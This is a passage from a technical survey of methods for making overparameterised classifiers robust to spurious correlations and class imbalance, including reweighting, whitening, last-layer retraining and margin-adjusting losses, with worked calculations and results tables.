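An example with $n = 100$ and $d = 20$ shows where the 7 comes from. The rare class has 20 examples and the common class has 80. Including an example in the training data moves its score a fraction of the way from what it would otherwise be to the target of 1. In a least-squares fit, these fractions add up to the number of dimensions, here 20 (ignoring the intercept). By the equations of Stromberg and colleagues, each class accounts for half of this total when the errors are equal. The score of each rare example therefore moves $10/20 = 50\%$ of the way, and that of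 each common example moves $10/80 = 12.5\%$.

The rare examples keep only 50% of their original shortfall, while the common ones keep 87.5%. A well-fitted example influences the classifier less, so the rare class needs extra weight. The two classes have equal influence when $\rho \times 20 \times 0.5 = 80 \times 0.875$, which gives $\rho = 7$.

The same argument explains why no weight can equalise the errors once $d/n$ exceeds $2\pi_+$. Half the dimensions would outnumber the rare examples, so each rare example would have to move more than 100% of the way to its target. As $d$ approaches this limit, which is 40 here, the learner memorises the rare examples almost completely, so they exert almost no pull and the required weight goes to infinity.

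The next table gives the errors for $\pi_+ = 0.2$, $d/n = 0.2$ and a signal of length 2, the setting of one of the paper's simulations. (The figures are solved from the paper's equations.)

| Training | Error on the rare class | Error on the common class |
|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 9.36% | 1.67% |
| Weight 4 | 5.65% | 4.09% |
| Weight 7 | 5.51% | 5.51% |
| Common class cut to the size of the rare one | 9.12% | 9.12% |

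Weighting does much better than discarding data here, the reverse of the result for networks that fit all their training data. Stromberg and colleagues say the weight of 7 strongly outperforms the weight of 4, but by their equations it lowers the higher of the two errors by only 0.14 points.

They also prove that the weight that equalises the two classes' errors minimises the higher of the two, assuming that a larger weight on the rare class always lowers that class's error. This assumption can fail in their model. At $d/n = 0.3$, the formula gives a weight of 13, with an error of 8.4% on both classes. The usual weight of 4 does better on both, with errors of 7.9% and 5.2%.

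Stromberg and colleagues tested the formula on real images by refitting the last layer of a ResNet-34. They set $d$ to the number of principal components that capture 99% of the variance, which was 3 for recognising straight hair in CelebA and 2 for telling aeroplanes from trucks. With 20 examples, the formula raises the weight from about 3.8 to 5.3 for hair and from about 10 to 21.5 for aeroplanes. The larger weights gave more balanced results, but aeroplanes were 9% of the data, so the 20 examples included only one or two of them.

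The limit may also help explain why sampling the groups equally did worse than DFR on CelebA. When Kirichenko and colleagues sampled the four validation groups equally often instead of discarding data, worst-group accuracy was 67.7%, compared with 88.3% for DFR. The validation set has 182 blond men, and the last layer has 2,048 dimensions. By analogy with the class formula, 2,048 is far too many dimensions for any weight to equalise the errors. The analogy is loose, since these are groups within classes and many of the dimensions may be nearly unused.

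### Whitening the features

In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) whiten a network's frozen features before fitting a linear classifier, called a linear probe, to them as the last layer. Their method needs no group labels. Whitening here gives the pooled features variance 1 in every direction, whereas DARE whitens each environment separately.

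The method targets the maximum-margin classifier's bias toward features that vary a lot. If a direction with variance $\lambda_k$ contributes an amount of size $v_k$ to a classifier's scores, it adds $v_k^2/\lambda_k$ to the classifier's squared length, which the maximum-margin classifier keeps as small as possible. A direction with 25 times the variance therefore adds 1/25 as much for the same contribution. If the background varies more than the bird in a network's features, the classifier will rely more on the background. After whitening, equal contributions add the same amount in every direction.

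On Waterbirds, whitening raised the worst-group accuracy of an ordinary linear probe by 13.5 percentage points. It also produced a significant gain on CelebA but not on MultiNLI, where negation words may not be a high-variance feature. Adding whitening to DFR or AFR improved results on Waterbirds but made no significant difference on the other two datasets.

Holstege and colleagues also prove a result for synthetic data with more noise features than examples. The core and spurious features each have noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and the spurious feature has correlation $\rho_{\text{tr}}$ with the label in training, apart from that noise. After whitening, the spurious weight divided by the core weight, with both features on the same scale, approaches

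$$\frac{\rho_{\text{tr}}\,\sigma^2}{1 + \sigma^2 - \rho_{\text{tr}}^2}.$$

The ratio no longer depends on the original scale of the spurious feature. In their simulation, $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\rho_{\text{tr}} = 0.8$, which gives a ratio of 0.02. With $\sigma = 1$ the ratio rises to 0.59, so whitening works much less well when the core feature is noisy.

Whitening would not help in the worked Gaussian case. When there are at least as many dimensions as examples, the whitened classifier is the shortest vector that gives every training example the same score. The maximum-margin classifier in the Gaussian case already has this property, so whitening leaves it essentially unchanged, and its spurious component is still 71 times its core component. Whitening removes a preference for large features, but it gives no information about which features are spurious.

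### When the frozen features lack the core signal

A new last layer can only use what the earlier layers have kept. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with images that show a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or truck, where the label depends on the photograph. When the digit agreed with the label in 99% of the training images, a refitted last layer recovered the label almost as well as a network trained without the digits. When the digit agreed with the label in every training image, the refitted layer did about as well as a layer refitted on a network trained only on the digits, which reached 61.4% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

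Pretraining also affects DFR's accuracy. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell from 92.9% to 53.9% when the network started from random weights instead of weights learned on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The network could not learn good features of birds from only 4,795 training images. On CelebA, which has 34 times as many images, worst-group accuracy fell only from 88.3% to 85.0%.

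Refitting the last layer also did little to reduce a strong bias toward texture over shape. On images whose shape and texture belong to different classes, 21.4% of a standard ImageNet network's predictions matched the shape. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, whereas training a whole network on those images gave 81.4%.

Sometimes the core signal is present in earlier layers but missing from the last. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, therefore fit the new classifier to selected features from every layer and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. This cannot help if no layer has learned the core feature, as can happen in the XOR task from the discussion of early stopping when counterexamples to the shortcut are rare enough. Every form of last-layer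 retraining depends on ordinary training learning core features along with spurious ones, but Hill and colleagues point out that there is still no substantial theory of why this happens in real networks.

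## Interpolating learners designed to be robust

Most of the methods that worked in earlier sections loosen the fit, discard examples or freeze most of the network. Other researchers keep all the data and the perfect fit, but change which of the many separating classifiers training produces. Networks often generalise well when they fit their training data perfectly, and these researchers argue that a robust method that preserved the fit would keep that benefit. In the Gaussian model with a reversed cue, a classifier that fit its training data perfectly was also invariant once it memorised the smaller environment's examples eight times as strongly as the rest.

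Adding ordinary weights to the loss does not lead to this classifier, because the effect of the weights fades as training continues. Several newer losses make the effect last. Wald and colleagues argue that designing robust interpolating learners faces "a fundamental obstacle". The positive results below are still valid, because each assumes something that their theorem excludes.

### Losses with a polynomial tail

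Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, blame the shape of the logistic loss, which falls off exponentially as an example's score $s = y\,(w\cdot x)$ grows. They replace it with

$$\ell(s) = \frac{1}{\big(s - (\kappa - 1)\big)^{\alpha}} \quad\text{for } s \ge \kappa,$$

where $\alpha > 0$. Below the switching point $\kappa$, any decreasing convex loss will do if it joins on smoothly.

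At high scores this loss is about $s^{-\alpha}$. Multiplying it by a weight $k$ has the same effect as dividing the score by $k^{1/\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 1$, a weight of 8 makes a score of 800 count as 100. Under the logistic loss, the same weight subtracts only $\ln 8 \approx 2.1$ from the score, which hardly changes a score of 800.

Wang and colleagues prove that on separable data, gradient descent with small steps converges to the direction that minimises

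$$\sum_i \frac{k_i}{\big(y_i\,(w\cdot x_i)\big)^{\alpha}} \quad\text{over } \|w\| = 1 \text{ with all scores positive.}$$

The weights $k_i$ are still there in the limit, so they affect the final classifier.

The effect of the weights $k_i$ is easy to calculate when the examples are nearly orthogonal. Each score is then roughly the coefficient $\beta_i$ with which the classifier memorises that example. Minimising $\sum_i k_i/\beta_i^{\alpha}$ with $\sum_i\beta_i^2$ fixed gives $\beta_i \propto k_i^{1/(\alpha+2)}$. At $\alpha = 1$ this is a cube root, so memorising an example eight times as strongly requires $8^3 = 512$ times the weight.

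The same cube appears in their main theorem, which concerns class imbalance and has no spurious feature. The two classes are clouds centred at $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, which are orthogonal and equally long. The common class has $\tau$ times as many training examples as the rare one, and the test data are balanced. If the weight on the rare class is within a factor of two of $\tau^3$, the error is at most

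$$\exp\left(-\frac{c\,n\,\|\mu\|^4}{\tau\,d}\right)$$

with high probability, where $\|\mu\|$ is the length of either centre. By contrast, the maximum-margin classifier has an error of at least 1/8 once $\tau$ exceeds a constant times $\sqrt{n/d}\,\|\mu\|^2$. Both results require very many dimensions and strong signals.

One of their simulations uses $n = 100$, $d = 10^6$, $\|\mu\|^2 \approx 1{,}030$ and $\tau = 10.1$. The table gives approximate errors for this setting, calculated from the coefficients above.

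| Weight on the rare class | Error on the rare class | Error on the common class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | below 0.1% |
| $\tau$ | 4% | below 0.1% |
| $\tau^3$ | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Wang and colleagues also kept training networks after they reached 100% training accuracy on two image tasks. One was telling cats from dogs, with ten times as many cats as dogs in the data, and the other was CelebA, cut to 2% of its training set. On both, weights improved test accuracy significantly more with the new loss than with the usual cross-entropy loss, by up to 9 percentage points. Raising the weights to a higher power helped further, but the cube made training unstable, so they stopped at the square on CelebA and at the power 1.5 on cats and dogs.

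### Losses that scale the scores

Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, change the scores themselves. Their vector-scaling loss gives each class or group $g$ three settings:

$$\ell(s) = \omega_g\,\log\big(1 + e^{\iota_g}\,e^{-\Delta_g s}\big).$$

At high scores the loss is about $\omega_g e^{\iota_g}e^{-\Delta_g s}$. The weight $\omega_g$ and the additive term $\iota_g$ shift the score by a fixed amount, which becomes negligible as scores grow, while the factor $\Delta_g$ multiplies the score, so its effect keeps growing.

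Their Theorem 1 makes this precise for two classes and any linearly separable data. As the limit on the length of $w$ is relaxed, the direction that minimises the loss approaches that of the cost-sensitive support vector machine, the solution of

$$\min_w \|w\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad y\,(w\cdot x) \ge \begin{cases}\delta & \text{for the rare class}\\ 1 & \text{for the common class,}\end{cases}$$

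where $\delta = \Delta_{\text{common}}/\Delta_{\text{rare}}$. At $\delta = 1$ this is the ordinary maximum-margin classifier. A larger $\delta$ keeps the boundary farther from the rare class. Neither $\omega_g$ nor $\iota_g$ appears in the limit. Kini and colleagues prove the corresponding result for groups.

Unequal margins move the boundary. Suppose, for example, that one feature distinguishes the birds, with values centred at −4 for landbirds and 4 for waterbirds, and a standard deviation of 1. The highest value among 3,498 landbirds is typically about −0.5, and the lowest among 56 waterbirds is about 1.8, because a smaller sample usually has less extreme values. Equal margins put the boundary halfway between these points, at 0.65, although the two types would have equal error at 0. With $\delta = 3.6$, the score $2x$ satisfies the constraints with equality, since it is 3.6 at the lowest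 waterbird value and −1 at the highest landbird value. The boundary moves to 0, and the error on new waterbirds falls from 0.04% to 0.003%.

The factors have a drawback early in training. When all scores are zero, $\Delta_g$ acts as an ordinary weight, and the rare class has the smaller weight, so training starts by favouring the common class. The loss includes the additive terms because they can offset this. In an experiment on imbalanced CIFAR-10, adding them raised training accuracy after 200 epochs from about 93% to 97%. After 300 epochs, the networks trained with and without them were both closer to a perfect fit, and their balanced test accuracies were very similar, as the theorem suggests.

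On Waterbirds, Kini and colleagues used a separate factor for each of the four groups and trained for 300 epochs. The table gives worst-group test accuracy for the loss alone and for the loss combined with group DRO.

| Loss | Alone | With group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 68.1% | 75.2% |
| Additive terms only | 70.1% | 74.3% |
| Factors only | 75.4% | 79.9% |
| Both | 76.7% | 78.9% |

The factors account for most of the gain. They also reduced the average gap in error between backgrounds, from 25.3 to 18.5 percentage points without group DRO. Kini and colleagues did not tune the factors, so these results probably understate what the loss can do. The accuracies are still well below the 89% that group subsampling reached and the 93% that last-layer retraining reached in other experiments on the same dataset.

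The two kinds of loss perform similarly. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the vector-scaling loss was two points more accurate than the polynomial loss on the cats and dogs, but only after a wider search over its settings had raised its accuracy by ten points. On CelebA the two losses performed about equally, and the polynomial loss did better when each was combined with group DRO. Cross-entropy on a subsampled dataset was also competitive on both tasks.

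### Choosing each training score

Neither of these theorems covers error under a changing spurious correlation. Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis (2022), in *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized*, analyze this error for the vector-scaling loss. Their data match the Gaussian model with $\theta = 1$ for a majority group and $\theta = -1$ for a minority group, so the larger of the two groups' errors is also the robust error.

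They prove that, with noise of variance 1 and $S = r_c^2 + r_s^2$, the worst-group error is at most $Q(cS/\sqrt{d})$ with high probability, for some positive constant $c$. The bound holds for any degree of imbalance, but it requires each group's factor $\Delta_g$ to be roughly that group's share of the data. It also requires $r_c \ge r_s$, meaning that the core signal is at least as strong as the spurious one. They also show that additive terms alone can leave an error that does not vanish.

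With enough dimensions, training under their conditions leads to a classifier that gives every example in group $g$ a score proportional to $1/\Delta_g$. Lai and Muthukumar (2024), in *Sharp analysis of out-of-distribution error*, start from such a classifier. Their margin-adjusted minimum-norm interpolator is the shortest $w$ that satisfies

$$y_i\,(w\cdot x_i) = t_g \quad\text{for every example } i \text{ in group } g,$$

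where the learner chooses the target scores $t_+$ for the majority and $t_-$ for the minority. Weights in the loss cannot change this solution, since every example already meets its target exactly. Changing the targets changes the solution directly.

They prove upper and lower bounds on each group's error that match up to constants. If $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the group sizes and $D = r_c^2 - r_s^2$, the minority error behaves like

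$$\exp\left(-C\,\frac{a_+ n_+ D^2 + a_- n_- S^2}{d}\right), \qquad a_\pm = \frac{n_\pm t_\pm^2}{n_+t_+^2 + n_-t_-^2}.$$

For the majority error, $S$ and $D$ trade places. Like Behnia and colleagues, they require $r_c \ge r_s$.

When the two signals are equally strong, $D = 0$ and the product $a_g n_g$ acts as an effective number of examples for group $g$. The simulations use 190 majority and 10 minority examples. With equal targets, the effective numbers are 180.5 and 0.5. With targets inversely proportional to group size, both are 9.5. The minority's effective number rises by a factor of 19 and the majority's falls by the same factor, so the gain in robustness lowers average accuracy. Raising the minority's target further made the majority the worse-performing group in the simulations.

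Adding a ridge penalty changes only the constants in these bounds, although a larger penalty did lower the worst-group error in simulations. Lai and Muthukumar leave open whether a learner that doesn't favour short vectors could improve on this trade-off.

### What the new margins achieve under the theorem's conditions

The assumption $r_c \ge r_s$ accounts for much of the success in these proofs. Let $B_1$ and $B_2$ be the total weights on the majority and minority examples. Apart from noise, a new minority example has the score

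$$r_c^2(B_1 + B_2) - r_s^2(B_1 - B_2) = D\,B_1 + S\,B_2.$$

If the core signal is at least as strong as the spurious one, this is positive for any positive weights. Even the plain average of $yx$ then does better than chance in the worst environment, and changing the margins only makes the error fall faster. The impossibility theorem instead assumes that the squared spurious signal is at least 32 times the squared core signal, so the guarantee of Behnia and colleagues can hold at every imbalance without contradicting the theorem.

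The theorem does apply to the same methods when the spurious signal is strong and the second environment merely lacks the cue. The next table uses the worked case from earlier sections, with 800 and 100 examples and a squared signal ratio of 80. It gives the spurious component divided by the core component when the learner sets the scores in environment 2 to a chosen multiple of those in environment 1. An absolute value of 1 or more means a robust error of at least 1/2. (These figures follow from the model and ignore chance overlaps.)

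| Score multiple | $\theta_2 = -1$ | $\theta_2 = 0$ | $\theta_2 = 1/2$ | Smallest normalised margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 71 | 76 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | −77 | 0.6 | 40 | 0.0001 |

The usual rule, which makes scores inversely proportional to group size, gives a multiple of 8. This multiple works perfectly when the cue is reversed. When the cue is absent or weaker, the classifier still has the margin of 0.0083 covered by the theorem, and it fails, as the theorem implies.

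A multiple of 1,000 succeeds at $\theta_2 = 0$, with a robust error of about 3% in five trillion dimensions. The learner keeps its training accuracy, but its margin in environment 1 is about 80 times too small for the theorem to apply. The polynomial loss with $\alpha = 1$ would need a weight of about a billion to get the same effect.

Kini and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for two Gaussian groups. They calculate that Equal Opportunity holds exactly at some margin ratio, which rises with the degree of overparameterisation. In the worked case at $\theta_2 = 0$, the ratio is about 46,000. At that ratio, the classifier no longer memorises environment 1 at all and classifies that environment's examples by the core signal alone.

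No multiple works at $\theta_2 = 1/2$, because both environments then contain the cue with the same sign and positive weights cannot cancel it. The learner also has to determine which case applies, because a multiple of 1,000 is disastrous when the cue is reversed. It could choose the multiple by comparing the environments on held-out data, but that would amount to Algorithm 1 without the negative weights.

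Wang and colleagues' theorem falls outside this analysis because it concerns a shortage of one class, and the test data differ from the training data only in how common each class is. Their experiment on CelebA does include a spurious feature, but its groups contain opposed correlations, and the weights require group labels.

### Using held-out predictions to discourage memorisation

Group labels are often unavailable, and *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method that doesn't need them in training. The paper first analyses ordinary training on data with one core feature, one spurious feature and, in some cases, noise specific to each example. In its theorem, the classifier fits the training data perfectly with or without the noise. Without the noise, this perfect fit is harmless because predictions on new inputs follow the core feature. With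 enough noise and a spurious feature on a large enough scale, predictions follow the spurious feature instead, because the classifier can memorise the training examples that the spurious feature gets wrong.

Their method, memorisation-aware training, first trains two networks on random halves of the data. Each network predicts the labels of the half it has not seen. These predictions tend to be wrong on examples that contradict the spurious feature. After a correction based on how often each class is mistaken for another, they give held-out probabilities $\bar p(\cdot \mid x)$. The final network, with outputs $f(x)$, then minimises the average of

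$$-\log\Big[\mathrm{softmax}\big(f(x_i) + \log \bar p(\cdot \mid x_i)\big)\Big]_{y_i}.$$

The softmax function turns the outputs into probabilities, and the subscript selects the correct label's probability. With two classes, a held-out probability of 0.9 for the correct label adds 2.2 to the example's score, while a probability of 0.1 subtracts 2.2. The network must therefore contribute 4.4 more to an exception's score than to a typical example's to reach the same loss, which strengthens the training pressure to learn a feature that explains both.

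The table compares worst-group test accuracy. Group DRO uses group labels in training and validation. Ordinary training and the first version of the new method use them only in validation, to choose settings.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 69.5% |
| Group DRO | 86.5% | 88.3% | 73.4% | 73.8% |
| Memorisation-aware | 88.1% | 90.5% | 74.6% | 74.0% |
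| Memorisation-aware, no group labels at all | 88.1% | 89.9% | 73.0% | 68.1% |

Bayat and colleagues also estimated how much each Waterbirds training example affects the network's own prediction for it. Under ordinary training, this effect was larger for minority examples. With the new method, it was smaller overall and similar across groups, which suggests that the network memorised less.

However, the loss allows a perfect fit. The shift for each example is a fixed number, so it behaves like the additive terms in the vector-scaling loss. A linear classifier trained long enough on separable data would converge to the maximum-margin classifier regardless of the shifts, and the impossibility theorem would apply. Bayat and colleagues stop training when worst-group validation accuracy no longer improves, so their networks do not necessarily interpolate. Their results are better evidence for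 combining held-out predictions with early stopping than for robust interpolation.

### Where interpolation helps under other kinds of shift

Robustness can also mean low error when only the input distribution changes. In *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024) study this for linear regression with noisy labels. They measure excess risk on the shifted data, which is the squared error beyond that of the best predictor there. They assume the inputs have $k$ strong directions and many weak ones, whose effective number is $R$. The weak directions absorb the label noise and make overfitting benign.

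Suppose the shift multiplies the variance of the strong directions by $a$ and that of the weak ones by $b$. Up to constants, the part of the excess risk that comes from label noise changes as follows:

$$\frac{k}{n} + \frac{n}{R} \quad\longrightarrow\quad a\,\frac{k}{n} + b\,\frac{n}{R}.$$

A shift can therefore lower the error of an interpolating model. In one simulation by Mallinar and colleagues, $n = 60$, $k = 10$, $a = 2$ and $b = 0.1$, and the weak directions have equal variance. By the formula, this shift helps below about 334 dimensions and hurts above that, because the strong directions dominate once there are enough weak ones. On real photographs, they found that blurring the test images reduced the error of a linear interpolating model, while adding noise increased it.

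Their bound has a separate term for any change in the true relation between inputs and label, and they note that no further analysis can reduce it. A spurious feature would contribute to this term. Their results show that interpolation can still work when the inputs change, but they offer no way to avoid features whose relation to the label changes.

The stability theorem of von Berg and colleagues uses another notion, the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. In principle, a large enough distance would also protect against a spurious shift, since changing $\theta$ from 1 to −1 moves an input by only $2r_s$, less than 1% of its length in the worked Gaussian case. But the average distance for a linear classifier in that model cannot exceed $\sqrt{r_c^2 + r_s^2 + \sigma^2}$, which is smaller than $2r_s$ under the theorem's conditions, so no linear classifier there can be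 stable enough in this sense to gain that protection.

The remaining question for this programme is how hard it is to find a good interpolating classifier among the bad ones. Chen and El Alaoui (2026), in *How abundant are good interpolators?*, answer it for test error without distribution shift. They pick a classifier uniformly at random from all linear classifiers that separate a training set by a given margin. One of their two data models is a pair of Gaussian clouds whose separation stays fixed as the dimension grows. When there are few enough examples per dimension, all but an exponentially small fraction of the separating classifiers have nearly the same error.

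Gradient descent on the logistic loss and a simple linear program both do better than this typical classifier over a wide range of settings. Good interpolating classifiers are thus extremely rare, yet standard algorithms find them. This supports the idea that it matters which perfect fit is chosen and that training can choose a good one. The impossibility theorem still holds, because its obstacle is missing information rather than the rarity of invariant classifiers.
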